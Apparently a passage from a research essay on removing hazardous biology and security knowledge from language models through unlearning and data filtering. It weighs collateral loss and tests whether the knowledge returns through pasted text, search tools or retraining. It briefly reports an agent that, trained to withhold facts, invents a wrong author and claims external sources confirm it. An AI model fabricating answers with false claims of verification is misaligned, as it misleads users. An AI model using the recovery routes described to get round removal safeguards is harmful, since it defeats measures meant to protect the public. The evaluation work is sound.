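The shortcut also makes low scores harder to interpret. Someone who knew no virology but always chose the longest answer would get 46%, well above the 31.2% of the unlearned Zephyr-7B. So the unlearned model may not resemble one that never learned the subject, because RMU may have disrupted how it processes such questions, including any shortcuts it used to answer them. A comparison by O'Brien and colleagues fits this explanation. Circuit breaking, another method that scrambles activations on hazardous text, lowered multiple-choice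 scores slightly more than filtering did, while filtering lowered scores slightly more when the choices were hidden. A model trained on filtered data could still use shortcuts but know fewer of the relevant facts.

Li and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, so a model could answer from a memorised sentence without understanding it. They suggest writing future questions from papers published after a model's training ends, or making the answers hard to search for. As it stands, WMDP is a reasonable check on whether unlearning a set of public papers worked, but a poor test of whether a model knows anything that isn't public.

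In one small comparison, scores on the computer security questions were also a poor guide to practical skill. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results for four open models on these questions and on Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from professional hacking competitions. A model passed a challenge if it succeeded in at least one of ten attempts.

| Model | WMDP computer security questions | Cybench challenges passed |
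|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 of 40 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 of 40 |
| Code World Model | 63.6% | 10 of 40 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 of 40 |

The model that scored highest on the questions passed the fewest challenges, and the lowest scorer passed the most. Four models and a gap of four challenges are weak evidence, and none of these models is close to the current frontier. But we'd expect this pattern if remembering facts about security and breaking into a system are largely different abilities.

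### Tests of knowledge that is hard to look up

Other benchmarks focus on what people can't easily find in a paper. Meta sorts its biology tests into three groups: public tests, which include WMDP; private tests of dual-use abilities, which include the Virology Capabilities Test (2025); and private tests of high-risk abilities, which include the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. "Public" here means that outsiders can get the questions, whether or not they could look up the answers.

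The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical laboratory virology, including *tacit knowledge*, which practitioners learn through experience and seldom write down. For example, someone who restores old tape recorders can feel when a belt is too slack, even if the written instructions give only its length.

Scoring is much stricter than in WMDP. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) defines accuracy as the share of questions for which the model selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. There is no partial credit, so picking the longest answer no longer works well. In the related Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, each question offers four to ten statements. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right once in 16 tries and a ten-statement question about once in 1,000.

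Current open models do well on these tests. Meta ran the 101 questions of the Virology Capabilities Test that need no images, and its Code World Model, a fairly small model built for programming, scored about the same as the human expert baseline. Reflection AI also left out the questions with images (172 of 279 in its version) and describes its own open model, Beam, as among the highest-performing models.

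In molecular biology, Beam scored 48.5%, and the 13 open models in the comparison ranged from 43.2% to 59.3%. SecureBio reported that the median expert scored below 33% on questions matched to each expert's field, which is lower than every model's score in the comparison. Reflection AI cautions that the test measures question answering, and that a high score doesn't establish whether a model can complete laboratory work or help a user do it better.

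A model trained largely on text can hold knowledge that people seldom write down. Some of it probably comes from scattered remarks in methods sections, theses and forum posts, where a novice would be unlikely to find it. The model may infer the rest from many reports of similar experiments. A literal restriction to knowledge that is not publicly available would spare the scattered remarks because they are published. It would permit removing what the model inferred, but there is no text to put in a forget set. A looser restriction, which spares only what novices can find, understand and use, would make both legitimate targets.

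That looser version is a fair criticism of WMDP. Li and colleagues could share only questions that were safe to publish, so unlearning research has concentrated on knowledge that is relatively easy to get elsewhere. A developer with access to the private tests could check how much this matters by unlearning the WMDP biology papers from a capable model and then giving it the Virology Capabilities Test. If the model's score fell sharply while its general ability stayed intact, that would suggest that practical skill depends on the published papers, which would be a reason to target them. If the score barely moved, unlearning would have removed what an attacker could most easily look up and left the knowledge that is hardest to replace.

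## Experiments on what removal costs

The third step in the case for the restriction is that removal takes published knowledge away from people who would have used it well. In experiments that measured part of this loss, models mostly kept their general knowledge, but early unlearning methods badly damaged their knowledge of the ordinary science closest to the target.

### What the two losses leave unprotected

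Li and colleagues' two methods, CUT and its successor RMU, add a forget loss on hazardous text to a retain loss on ordinary text, and α sets the weight of the retain loss. RMU pushes the activations for every token of hazardous text towards the same fixed random target, whatever the token means, and makes them unusually large. Li and colleagues found that later layers then process these activations poorly. RMU changes the weights in only three layers and alternates between biology and computer security.

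Researchers choose the weighting α by trial and error. For CUT, Li and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10,000 and settled on 5,000 for Zephyr-7B and 7 for Yi-34B, a larger open model. The values probably differ partly because the two models' activations differ in size. There is no principle for predicting how much ordinary knowledge a given α will preserve.

The forget and retain losses don't cover text outside the two sets. If the forget set holds the documents about the tape recorder and the retain set holds encyclopedia articles, a general textbook on magnetic tape is in neither. Its vocabulary is close to that of the forget set, so weight changes that make the model worse at one will probably make it worse at the other. The same is true of an introductory virology textbook when the forget set consists of virology papers.

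### An average over 57 subjects

Li and colleagues tested what their models kept with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from law to astronomy. They removed biology and computer security knowledge together. These are their 2024 results for CUT, in per cent; random guessing would score 25%.

| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
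| WMDP biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| WMDP computer security | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| WMDP chemistry (not a target) | 44.2 | 40.5 | 54.4 | 50.2 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| MMLU college biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
| MMLU computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |

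Unlearning removed nearly all of Zephyr's measurable knowledge of WMDP biology and lowered its overall MMLU score by only 1.5 points, but its virology score fell to the level of guessing. Yi-34B's computer security score fell from 59 points above guessing to 21 points above, a loss of almost two-thirds of the knowledge the test could detect.

These losses barely show in the average because each subject is a small part of it. If all 57 subjects count equally, a fall of 38 points in one lowers the average by two-thirds of a point. A model could lose all its knowledge of virology and still have almost the same overall score.

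Some of the subject scores are imprecise. The two computing tests have 100 questions each, so Zephyr's fall in college computer science amounts to three questions. The virology test may also contain flawed questions, since GPT-4 scored only 58.2% on it, compared with 93.9% on college biology. Still, Yi-34B scored almost as high as GPT-4 in virology before unlearning, and fell nearly to the level of random guessing afterward.

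CUT was nonetheless a large improvement on earlier methods. One of these, LLMU, lowered Zephyr's WMDP biology score by just 6 points and its MMLU score by 13. Zephyr's score on a test of conversation fell from 7.33 to 1.00 under LLMU, but only to 7.20 under CUT. RMU did about as well as CUT on average, and somewhat better on Yi-34B, where MMLU fell by 2 points. Li and colleagues say RMU still "unlearns too much".

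These results help explain why they chose not to remove chemistry. Chemistry scores still fell by about 4 points when they removed the other two subjects.

### The same loss in harmless subjects

The damage to virology might be specific to dangerous biology. Li and colleagues also used CUT and RMU to try to remove physics, law and economics from Zephyr-7B, with openly licensed textbooks as forget sets. For each subject, they then tested the model on a related subject that they wanted it to keep.

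| Subject removed | Neighbour tested | Before | After CUT | After RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Mathematics | 34.6% | 33.5% | 29.2% |
| Law | Jurisprudence | 71.3% | 32.4% | 37.0% |
| Economics | Econometrics | 45.6% | 36.8% | 41.2% |

Unlearning law with CUT removed most of the model's knowledge of jurisprudence. It also lowered the overall MMLU score from 58.6% to 50.8%, so the damage extended well beyond jurisprudence. Neither subject is hazardous, which suggests that the losses in virology come from its closeness to the unlearned material.

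Removing physics with RMU caused only a small fall in Zephyr's mathematics score, but that fall was more than half of the model's roughly 10-point margin over guessing. A weak model can't lose many points on a subject where it scores barely above guessing, so a small fall may be a poor guide to how much a stronger model would lose.

Whether a loss counts as collateral depends on where the developer meant to draw the boundary, and a forget set of textbooks or papers doesn't specify that boundary. The loss of jurisprudence could reasonably be considered intended, because jurisprudence is part of law, and a similar argument applies to virology.

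### A model that never reads the documents

Filtering might be more precise, because the developer can decide which documents to remove one by one. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models that differed only in whether their data was filtered, on about 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages. Developers usually add better material in a final phase, which here was 50 billion tokens, half from web pages and half from other sources such as scientific papers and Wikipedia.

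The researchers built the filter's keyword list by having Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, extract scientific terms from 15,231 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. The model then checked whether each term was relevant to biological risk, and the researchers kept 6,178 terms for which a large enough share of uses came from hazard-related papers. They trained the classifier on 198,184 documents, including forget-set papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles so that the classifier would recognise the content outside journals.

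The "strong" filter uses only the keyword list in both phases, and it dropped 9.36% of documents in the final phase. The "weak" filter adds the classifier in the final phase, where it dropped 4.96% of documents and replaced them with ones that the list had flagged but the classifier had approved.

The keyword list casts a very wide net. A random sample of 100 terms includes "bioinformatics", "microcephaly", "immunosuppressive therapies" and "inactivated vaccine". Llama 3.3 70B also judged about 75,000 web documents that the list had flagged, and called only about 11% of them hazard-related. If that share is roughly right, about nine in ten of the documents the strong filter dropped from the web pages were off target. With some 410 million documents in the main phase, that would be around 30 million documents. Llama's labels aren't ground truth, but the classifier points the same way. When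 O'Brien and colleagues made it drop only what it considered more likely than not to be hazard-related, the share of documents lost in the main phase fell from 8.42% to 0.94%. (They trained the classifier partly on Llama's labels, so this isn't an independent check.)

Removing so much text had surprisingly little effect on the scores. The table shows results for the two stricter versions of the WMDP biology test, then MMLU, then LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

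| Filter in main phase / final phase | WMDP, shortcuts removed | WMDP, choices hidden | MMLU | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 47.1% |
| Keywords / keywords (strong) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 47.3% |
| Keywords / keywords and classifier (weak) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 54.1% |
| Keywords and classifier / the same | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 51.8% |
| Keywords and classifier / keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 48.9% |

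The weak filter removed about as much hazardous knowledge as the strong one and barely lowered the MMLU score. So the documents that were flagged by keywords but kept by the classifier in the final phase apparently didn't need to be removed. The two models with the lowest MMLU scores used only keywords in their final phase. That fits the idea that careless filtering removes useful science, although five models are too few to be sure.

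Chance differences between training runs may also be large. With the weak filter, the model's score on LAMBADA, which tests how well it finishes a passage, rose by 7 points, though there is no obvious reason why leaving out virology would help with that. O'Brien and colleagues report no apparent net loss of abilities outside biology, and their numbers support that, but they could easily have missed a real loss of a point or two.

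### What those tests could have missed

O'Brien and colleagues split MMLU into two parts, one with 53 non-biology subjects and the other with high-school and college biology. They used the second part to check whether a model kept the ordinary biology it should know. They left virology and medical genetics out of both parts because those topics overlap heavily with WMDP.

It makes sense to leave those subjects out of a test of "unrelated" knowledge, but Li and colleagues had found the worst damage there. The filter removes the kind of text that explains how a common vaccine works, and if a student asked the filtered model about this and got a poor answer, neither part of the exam would have detected the problem.

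Medical knowledge is also at risk. Clinical knowledge, anatomy and two medical subjects are among the 53 in the average, so if a model lost 10 points in all four, the average would fall by less than one point. Because the keyword list has so many medical terms, I'd want to see those four scores separately before concluding that doctors lose nothing.

The experiment doesn't show whether filtering makes a model worse at explaining a paper, planning an experiment or noticing a mistake in one, because the models had no chat training and answered short questions. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text might affect behaviour in ways that standard benchmarks miss. They also stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP biology. A model at that level has little advanced virology to lose, just as Zephyr had little mathematics to lose, and a frontier model would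 have far more.

Finding out is expensive. The compute contract for the project's pretraining runs came to $476,000, for models well below the frontier of their day.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document-level filter can discard a whole textbook chapter because of one paragraph on a hazardous topic. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing only the offending tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping biology. A classifier labelled each token in a collection of educational web text. The researchers then either excluded the medical tokens from the training loss or did that and also replaced them with a blank marker.

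Experiments on models with 521 million weights varied how much text the filters removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens. For any given loss of ability in medicine, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did.

They also trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights and measured how much filtering slowed the learning of medicine. A 30-fold slowdown means that a model trained on filtered text predicts medical articles only as well as a model trained on all the text with one-thirtieth of the computation. For the largest models, document filtering slowed learning roughly 30-fold and token filtering more than 7,000-fold. Both slowdowns grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of larger models, though 1.8 billion weights is still very small.

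Rathi and Radford's largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. The researchers saw no noticeable loss on MMLU's biology questions or its non-medical subjects. On common health questions with free-form answers, another model judged the token-filtered models correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered one. Answers to ordinary requests showed no major decline.

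They also tested whether filtering makes it harder to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, since a model that has never learned about a danger might fail to recognise such a request. Refusal training on medical questions worked better on the token-filtered models than on the unfiltered one.

This experiment is the best evidence so far that removal can be precise, but it removes an entire field. Rathi and Radford treat virology as part of medicine, so they count its loss as a success. A developer who wants to keep introductory virology and remove only the hazardous knowledge closely related to it needs a much finer distinction, which the classifier has to make in almost every sentence. The experiment also illustrates the loss that supporters of the restriction worry about, since a model that answers common health questions this badly has lost very valuable public knowledge.

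Rathi and Radford also describe earlier Anthropic work from 2025. Chen and colleagues used classifiers to filter out documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and found this effective and robust. Shilov and colleagues worked on gradient routing, which is meant to confine a capability to one part of a model during training so that a developer can delete that part. In principle, gradient routing tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does, because text that the classifier misses may still train the part that already handles the subject.

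### Specifying what to keep

Developers also need precise ways to edit models they have already trained. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, argue that the retain set in effect defines what a model forgets. They tested this with famous events and people. For example, they broke the 1986 Challenger disaster down into 25 facts to remove. They then graded the knowledge they wanted to keep by how close it was to the disaster, from other facts about the shuttle, through the loss of the shuttle Columbia, to unrelated accidents and general knowledge.

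They first trained with a limited set of questions like those of an earlier benchmark. The original model, Llama-3.2-3B, answered 44% of the questions about the shuttle correctly. After unlearning, it scored zero with four of the six methods, and 12% and 16% with the other two. General knowledge scores barely changed for five of the six. With RMU, for example, the general knowledge score fell from 86% to 84% and the shuttle score from 44% to zero, the same pattern Li and colleagues found in virology.

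Peleg and colleagues count a fact as forgotten only if no question reveals it, including reworded, reversed and indirect questions. By that standard, RMU removed none of the 25 target facts, though it did remove neighbouring ones.

Unlearning sometimes damaged a model's handling of a word even in unrelated questions. Peleg and colleagues asked which letter is the first to appear a second time in the word "Challenger", a question that has nothing to do with spaceflight. The original model answered correctly, but the RMU model repeated the word "Answer". The name had appeared only in text to forget, so nothing in the training distinguished its other uses. The equivalent in biology would be a model that falters whenever a harmless question contains the word "pathogen".

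They then trained again with questions that showed the boundary between what to remove and what to keep, including harmless uses of the same words and harmless questions in the same form. Most methods improved a lot. GradDiff, a simple method, rose from 24% to 45% on all the knowledge to be kept, compared with 51% for the original model. The team's own method, JensUn++, scored 50.5%, and the resulting model revealed none of the 25 facts. RMU scored almost as high, but its model still revealed all 25.

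Some of the damage that Li and colleagues measured may therefore be avoidable with a method that, unlike RMU, works well with retain text close to the target. Scaling this up would be hard. Even twenty-five facts about one event need a carefully graded set of neighbours, and the WMDP biology forget set has over 24,000 papers. Someone would have to specify which questions a model should still answer across a large part of virology.

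Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tries to protect the neighbours mathematically. The method pairs each hazardous request with a harmless one that resembles it, such as checking a security patch and exploiting the flaw it fixes. It then works as follows:

1. Run the harmless requests through the model and record the activation *x* that enters a layer at each of the N tokens.
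2. Compute K = (1/N) Σ x xᵀ, a matrix that records the directions in which harmless activations are large.
3. Take the main directions of K, as many as it takes to cover 95% of the harmless activity, and put them in the columns of a matrix V.
4. Form P = I − V Vᵀ, which deletes any part of an activation that lies along those directions.
5. Multiply every change to the layer's weights, ΔW, by P, so that the layer applies ΔW P instead.

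If a harmless activation lies entirely within the protected directions, P x = 0, so the change doesn't affect it. The protection is incomplete because up to 5% of the harmless activity lies outside those directions, and a harmless request unlike any in the sample may have more of its activity outside them.

A two-dimensional example shows how this protection limits removal. Suppose the activations for harmless requests all point east. The method then leaves the eastward part of every activation alone and changes only the northward part. It can change a hazardous request's activation by any amount if it points north, but can barely change one that points almost due east. The method can therefore remove less of a hazard that has more in common with ordinary science.

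In Ronchetti's experiments, the harmless directions took up only 8% of the available dimensions on average, leaving plenty of room for changes. One version of the method, which edits the weights in a single step, kept at least 99.6% accuracy on the matched harmless requests. But it lowered the WMDP computer security score of Gemma, a small Google model, only from 41.1% to 39.1%. On IBM's Granite the score fell from 38.4% to 31.5%. A second version, which uses further training, cut one model's compliance with hazardous requests from 22.5% to 3.9%, but Gemma's only from 30.6% to 23.3%. CUT had removed all of Zephyr's measurable WMDP security knowledge but also damaged its ordinary security knowledge. Ronchetti's method avoids most of that kind of damage, but often leaves much of the hazard in place.

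### Whether public knowledge costs more to remove

Ronchetti gives three reasons why hazardous and ordinary science are *entangled*, meaning that a change to one affects the other. First, both use the same vocabulary. Second, a model's earlier layers represent them similarly, and the two diverge mainly in later layers. Third, models store more concepts than they have dimensions, so even unrelated concepts share weights.

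The first two reasons apply strongly to published precursors. A method for measuring how well a virus infects cells is a step towards some hazards, but vaccine researchers use it too, and textbooks explain it in the same terms as the rest of virology. We should therefore expect removing a precursor like this to damage more of a model's other knowledge than removing an isolated fact, such as the length of the tape recorder's drive belt. The losses in jurisprudence, in virology and on the shuttle questions support this.

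Supporters of the restriction can therefore argue that sparing published knowledge would avoid much of the most damaging removal, since other people tend to build on what is published. It could also reduce the amount of text lost to filtering. If the filter drops whole documents, removing a fact that appears in 10,000 documents discards far more text than removing one that appears in ten.

But entanglement and publicity are different properties. Peleg and colleagues chose the Salem witch trials as another target because they considered them an isolated episode that a model could forget with few side effects, whereas the Challenger disaster is closely connected to the rest of spaceflight. Both events are widely documented in public sources. Similarly, Li and colleagues expected that removing the history of biological weapons programmes would do little damage to other knowledge, although much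 of that history is online. Removing an unpublished laboratory trick could do much more damage if the trick depends on the same understanding as routine virology.

None of these five studies tests whether the collateral loss from unlearning depends on how public the target is. An experiment could test this with harmless facts of four kinds: well known and isolated, well known and entangled with other knowledge, obscure and isolated, and obscure and entangled. Researchers would unlearn the same number of each kind and measure the effect on related facts. If removing well-known facts did more damage even when they were equally entangled, public availability would itself be a reason to expect high collateral loss. If only entanglement mattered, a developer worried about collateral loss would do better to measure entanglement directly, because limiting unlearning to unpublished knowledge would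 spare some public knowledge that can be removed with little damage and still allow the removal of unpublished knowledge that takes a lot of ordinary science with it.

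## Experiments on whether removed knowledge returns

If a fact removed from a model is still in print, anyone can supply it again by pasting the text into a prompt or giving the model a search tool. Someone who holds the weights can also retrain the model on the text. Researchers have tested both supplying the text and retraining on it, mostly with single facts that were easy to find.

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, coined the term "ununlearning" for cases where a prompt reintroduces removed knowledge and the model behaves as though it had never lost it. They argued that even *exact* unlearning can't prevent this. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, define exact unlearning as producing a model statistically indistinguishable from one trained without the forget set. Such a model can still learn from its prompt, so Shumailov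 and colleagues concluded that developers who want to keep certain content out of a model's answers also need content filters.

### Answering with the abstract at hand

O'Brien and colleagues could test this almost directly, because their filtered models had never read the documents the filter caught. They took the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers from the WMDP forget set and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write multiple-choice questions from them. Each question needed a single correct answer that experts would know without the abstract. It also had to be hard for non-experts without the abstract and trivial with it. The models then answered the questions closed-book and open-book.

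The filtered models did badly closed-book. With the abstract in the prompt they did well, as did the unfiltered model.

The instructions for writing the questions made this likely. If an abstract makes a question trivial for someone with no training in biology, it should do the same for a model that reads English reasonably well. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a filtered model could do with a difficult paper, but it is some evidence that a model can understand a short text about a hazardous topic without having been trained on that topic. Rathi and Radford mention a similar surprise from work on early language models, in which researchers prompted a model to produce basic French, although its training data seemingly contained no French.

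Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations, gave a different result because it interferes with reading as well as recall. When O'Brien and colleagues added it to their filtered models, the models answered fewer questions correctly even when the prompt contained the answer. However, its effect faded quickly when the team trained the models further on unrelated text, as a company might do to adapt a model to its business. The same training did not undo the effect of filtering. None of the defences withstood a combination of attacks.

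A model that can't process a virology abstract also can't summarise it for a student or a vaccine researcher. This is a serious loss because supplying the text is the obvious way to restore useful knowledge that was removed. The suggestion that companies could give trusted users a database of dual-use papers would work only if the model could read them.

*Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) treats this loss as a defect to repair. It describes how unlearning can stop a model from using a fact even when the prompt contains it, and adds a third term to the usual two losses:

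L = λ_f · L_forget + λ_r · L_retain + λ_c · L_context

When the prompt contains the forgotten fact, the context term rewards the model for answering as the original model would. The λs set the balance between the three aims, and performance did not depend much on λ_c. The method is intended to produce a model that can't recall the fact but can use it when someone supplies it.

Whether a model should be able to read a hazardous paper that a user pastes in depends on what the user lacks. The user already has the paper, so blocking the model withholds only an explanation, but a novice may need that explanation.

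### Search tools and ordinary facts

A user has to find a text before pasting it in, but an *agent*, a model that can call tools, read the results and decide what to do next, can find the text itself. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much removed knowledge an unlearned model recovers this way. They are a different team from the one that filtered weapons documents at Anthropic.

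Their targets were ordinary public facts. One benchmark, RWKU, tests knowledge of famous people, and the team used its first 100. The other, MUSE Books, covers the Harry Potter novels. The agents could search the web, Wikipedia, and a database of summaries about famous people or passages from the novels. The models were small, open Qwen models with 4 to 8 billion weights.

The table gives results for Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), an unlearning method that makes the target answers less likely than they were in the original model. For famous people, the score measures how much of the reference answer a response reproduces in the right order. For the novels, the score is MUSE's own measure of the model's knowledge. A higher score means the responses contained more of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

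| Targets and model | Original, no tools | Unlearned, no tools | Original, with tools | Unlearned, with tools | Unlearned and trained not to retrieve, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, Qwen-3-4B | 57.7 | 44.6 | 74.6 | 68.6 | 47.5 |
| People, Qwen-2.5-7B | 49.3 | 35.1 | 67.6 | 61.7 | 41.5 |
| People, Qwen-3-8B | 58.2 | 28.3 | 86.7 | 86.0 | 33.8 |
| Novels, Qwen-3-4B | 37.9 | 9.7 | 43.3 | 29.8 | 15.8 |
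| Novels, Qwen-2.5-7B | 17.7 | 10.0 | 34.9 | 32.9 | 22.4 |

With tools, every unlearned model recovered much of what it had lost, and four of the five scored higher than the original model had without tools. Because tools also help the original model, it is fairer to compare the two models when both can search. In every row, search removed more than half of the effect of unlearning. Unlearning lowered the Qwen-3-8B score on famous people by 29.9 points without tools and by 0.7 points with them. The effect lasted best for the novels on Qwen-3-4B, where the drop was 28.2 points without tools and 13.5 with them.

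Chen and colleagues checked that the agent software itself wasn't responsible. With all the tools switched off, the unlearned Qwen-3-4B agent scored 45.8 on famous people, close to the 44.6 it scored as a plain chat model. Unlearned agents also generally called tools more often than the original models did on questions about the forgotten people, as would be expected if they couldn't recall the answers.

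How much of this applies to hazardous knowledge depends on how easy the facts are to find. One question was which collection of novellas marked Stephen King's major departure from horror. The agent searched Wikipedia, and the top result was the entry for the correct answer, *Different Seasons*, with a summary that mentioned both the novellas and the contrast with horror. The question contained every search term the agent needed. A precursor described in a specialist journal under a name the user has never heard would be much harder to find.

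The effect would probably go in the same direction in other settings, but its size may differ. The test conditions were close to the best possible for search, although the agents were weak by current standards, and better agents will find more obscure facts.

### Training an agent not to retrieve

The last column of the table shows the results after Chen and colleagues trained the unlearned models not to search for the forgotten facts. In this training, the agent makes several attempts at each question in a simulated environment, and a separate model judges each attempt as a whole, including the searches. On a forgotten fact, the agent earns 1 point for declining to answer, loses half a point for a risky search that exposes nothing, and loses 2 points for revealing the answer. On other questions, it earns points for correct answers and loses points for refusing unnecessarily.

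This training undid much of the recovery. On famous people, the Qwen-3-8B agent's score fell from 86.0 to 33.8, compared with 28.3 for the unlearned model without tools. Most of this reduction remained when the team replaced the search tools with others of the same kind. The reduction was smaller when prompts strongly directed the agent to use retrieval. In the worst case, the Qwen-3-4B agent scored 59.6 with this training and 89.9 without it on the same prompts.

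The side effects varied. The score on neighbouring facts that the agent should still give fell from 60.6 to 55.8 for Qwen-3-4B but rose from 80.7 to 85.7 for Qwen-3-8B. Accuracy on unfamiliar tools unrelated to the forgotten facts fell from 92.5% to 87.5%, a difference of two tasks out of 40. The Qwen-3-4B agent's final score also depended considerably on the choice of judge model. It was 53.1 and 60.0 with two other judge models, instead of 47.5, and the larger of those two models gave the worse result.

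Some of the improvement came from false answers. When asked who wrote *The Lurking Fear and Other Stories*, the trained agent ran a poor search on a film database, then named Ramsey Campbell instead of H. P. Lovecraft and said that external knowledge confirmed this. The scoring rules for forgotten facts penalise revealing the truth but not making something up. A user with an innocent question would get a confident error about a fact they could find in an encyclopedia.

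This kind of training would probably add little for hazardous facts on the open web, because the user can usually run the same search without the agent. It would achieve more where the agent searches better than the user, for example by turning a vague description into the right technical term.

Chen and colleagues had in mind a developer who releases a model's weights and can't control which tools people attach to it. Rathi and Radford point out that developers who keep the weights can also use classifiers on a model's inputs, outputs or internal activations to stop users from reaching dangerous capabilities.

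### When search makes the scores worse

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) got what looks like the opposite result in *Can Agents Truly Forget?* They applied three unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to make each model forget ten of the 200 fictitious authors in TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions about each author. The six resulting models then answered questions from their weights alone, with a "memory" of saved notes, with a search tool covering a fixed offline collection of web pages, or with both.

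The score measures word overlap with the reference answer, with deductions for missing and superfluous words. These are averages over the six models.

| What the model could use | Forgotten authors | Other authors |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | 29.7 | 34.9 |
| Weights and memory | 33.7 | 56.8 |
| Weights and search | 12.9 | 17.3 |
| Weights, memory and search | 20.6 | 39.8 |

Search lowered the score on forgotten authors for all six models, but it also halved the average score on authors the models were supposed to remember. These agents were probably bad at using the tool. With search, the three Qwen models gave no answer to between 24.5% and 58% of the questions about forgotten authors. Two of the Llama models called the tool on 96% of those questions and never returned an empty answer, but still did badly. Lin and colleagues suggest that unlearning left the weights in conflict with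 the search results. However, they didn't run the original models with search, so the tool set-up may have caused the low scores instead. They acknowledge that the low scores on remembered authors limit what anyone can conclude about recovery through tools.

The paper also contradicts itself about what the search collection contained. The collection included records for all 200 authors, according to the description of how the team built it, but a caption says that neither the memory nor the search tool ever contained the forgotten facts. If the caption is right, search could not have restored those facts.

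Low scores are also hard to interpret. One question asked about an author whose style was strongly influenced by a lawyer father and a zoologist mother. An unlearned model mentioned neither parent, invented a childhood split between town and country, and still scored 22.5. Small changes around that level may have nothing to do with the removed facts.

The two agent studies are therefore compatible. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the facts came back because the tools clearly held the answers and the agents could use them. Lin and colleagues show that attaching a search tool doesn't guarantee this. Their study tested harmless knowledge about fictional authors, so it gives no estimate for biology or computer security. It suggests that recovery depends on how well an agent searches, which varies between models and is likely to improve.

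### Reading an answer and completing a task

All these experiments use one question at a time, and the question identifies the missing knowledge. Practical tasks seldom do. The owner of the tape recorder can ask how long the drive belt is, and an agent with a search tool will find the hobbyists' newsletter. She won't ask about the change of motor, because she doesn't know about it. A model that learned about the change in training may mention it unprompted. A model without that knowledge has no reason to look for the chief engineer's obituary, so it gives her the wrong belt length, even though the source it cites is accurate.

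An open-book test avoids this problem because the researcher has already chosen the passage. A search tool solves part of it, but someone still has to realise they need to search.

Small differences in accuracy also build up over a long task. Suppose a task needs 20 facts and one wrong fact spoils it. An agent that gets each fact right 99% of the time completes the task about 82% of the time (0.99^20), while an agent that gets each fact right 90% of the time completes it about 12% of the time. The two agents differ by 9 percentage points on single questions and by about 70 points on the whole task.

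The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody can correct them. But an agent can notice that a step has failed, read the error and search again, which would narrow the gap. Feedback is quick in computer security, since code either runs or doesn't. In a laboratory, a failure may take days to show and have many possible causes, so missing knowledge could matter more there.

The size of the gap in practice is unknown. Measuring it would require giving two versions of a capable model, one with the target knowledge and one without, the same long, harmless task and the same search tool. Xu and colleagues point out that WMDP measures answers to questions about hazardous knowledge, not harmful action. They also argue that removing knowledge from a model doesn't establish that it has been removed from a system with memory and tools around the model. Closed-book scores can therefore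 overstate what removal achieves in such a system. Open-book scores can have the opposite problem, making it seem that a model with a search tool has regained everything it lost.

### Retraining on published text

Further training can put knowledge back into the weights, and if the knowledge is public, so is the text needed to train on. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training their filtered models on papers from the WMDP forget set. The models substantially resisted relearning through 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. The difference would make sense if most unlearning only suppresses knowledge and leaves it largely in place, since a filtered model has to learn the subject from the beginning.

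They concede that this isn't much training in absolute terms. Anyone equipped to train a model briefly can train it for longer at little extra cost, so they expect the obstacle to be getting good training text. They infer from WMDP, which cost over $200,000, that a high-quality collection could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. They add that collecting text on the actual hazards may be substantially harder.

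The $200,000 is a poor guide to the cost of collecting papers, because it also paid for thousands of questions that experts wrote and checked. The papers came from a free public database. A collection is also easy to copy, and once one group has paid for it or released a model retrained on it, others can avoid the expense. O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about the argument and note that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset affects the results of training on it.

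Still, the argument has some force when applied to novices working alone. They would have to know which papers matter, which is much of what they lack, and an expert who could choose the papers would need the model less. As a precaution, the team also withheld the text its filter had removed, although nearly all of it came from openly available web pages.

A rise in test scores after retraining doesn't always mean that the knowledge has returned. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget set with false information, using subtle changes in one version and obvious ones in another. They hoped that training on this text would make the real knowledge harder to relearn, but it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that biology-like text helped the models exploit shortcuts in the tests. Some of the apparent recovery after training on accurate papers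 could have the same cause.

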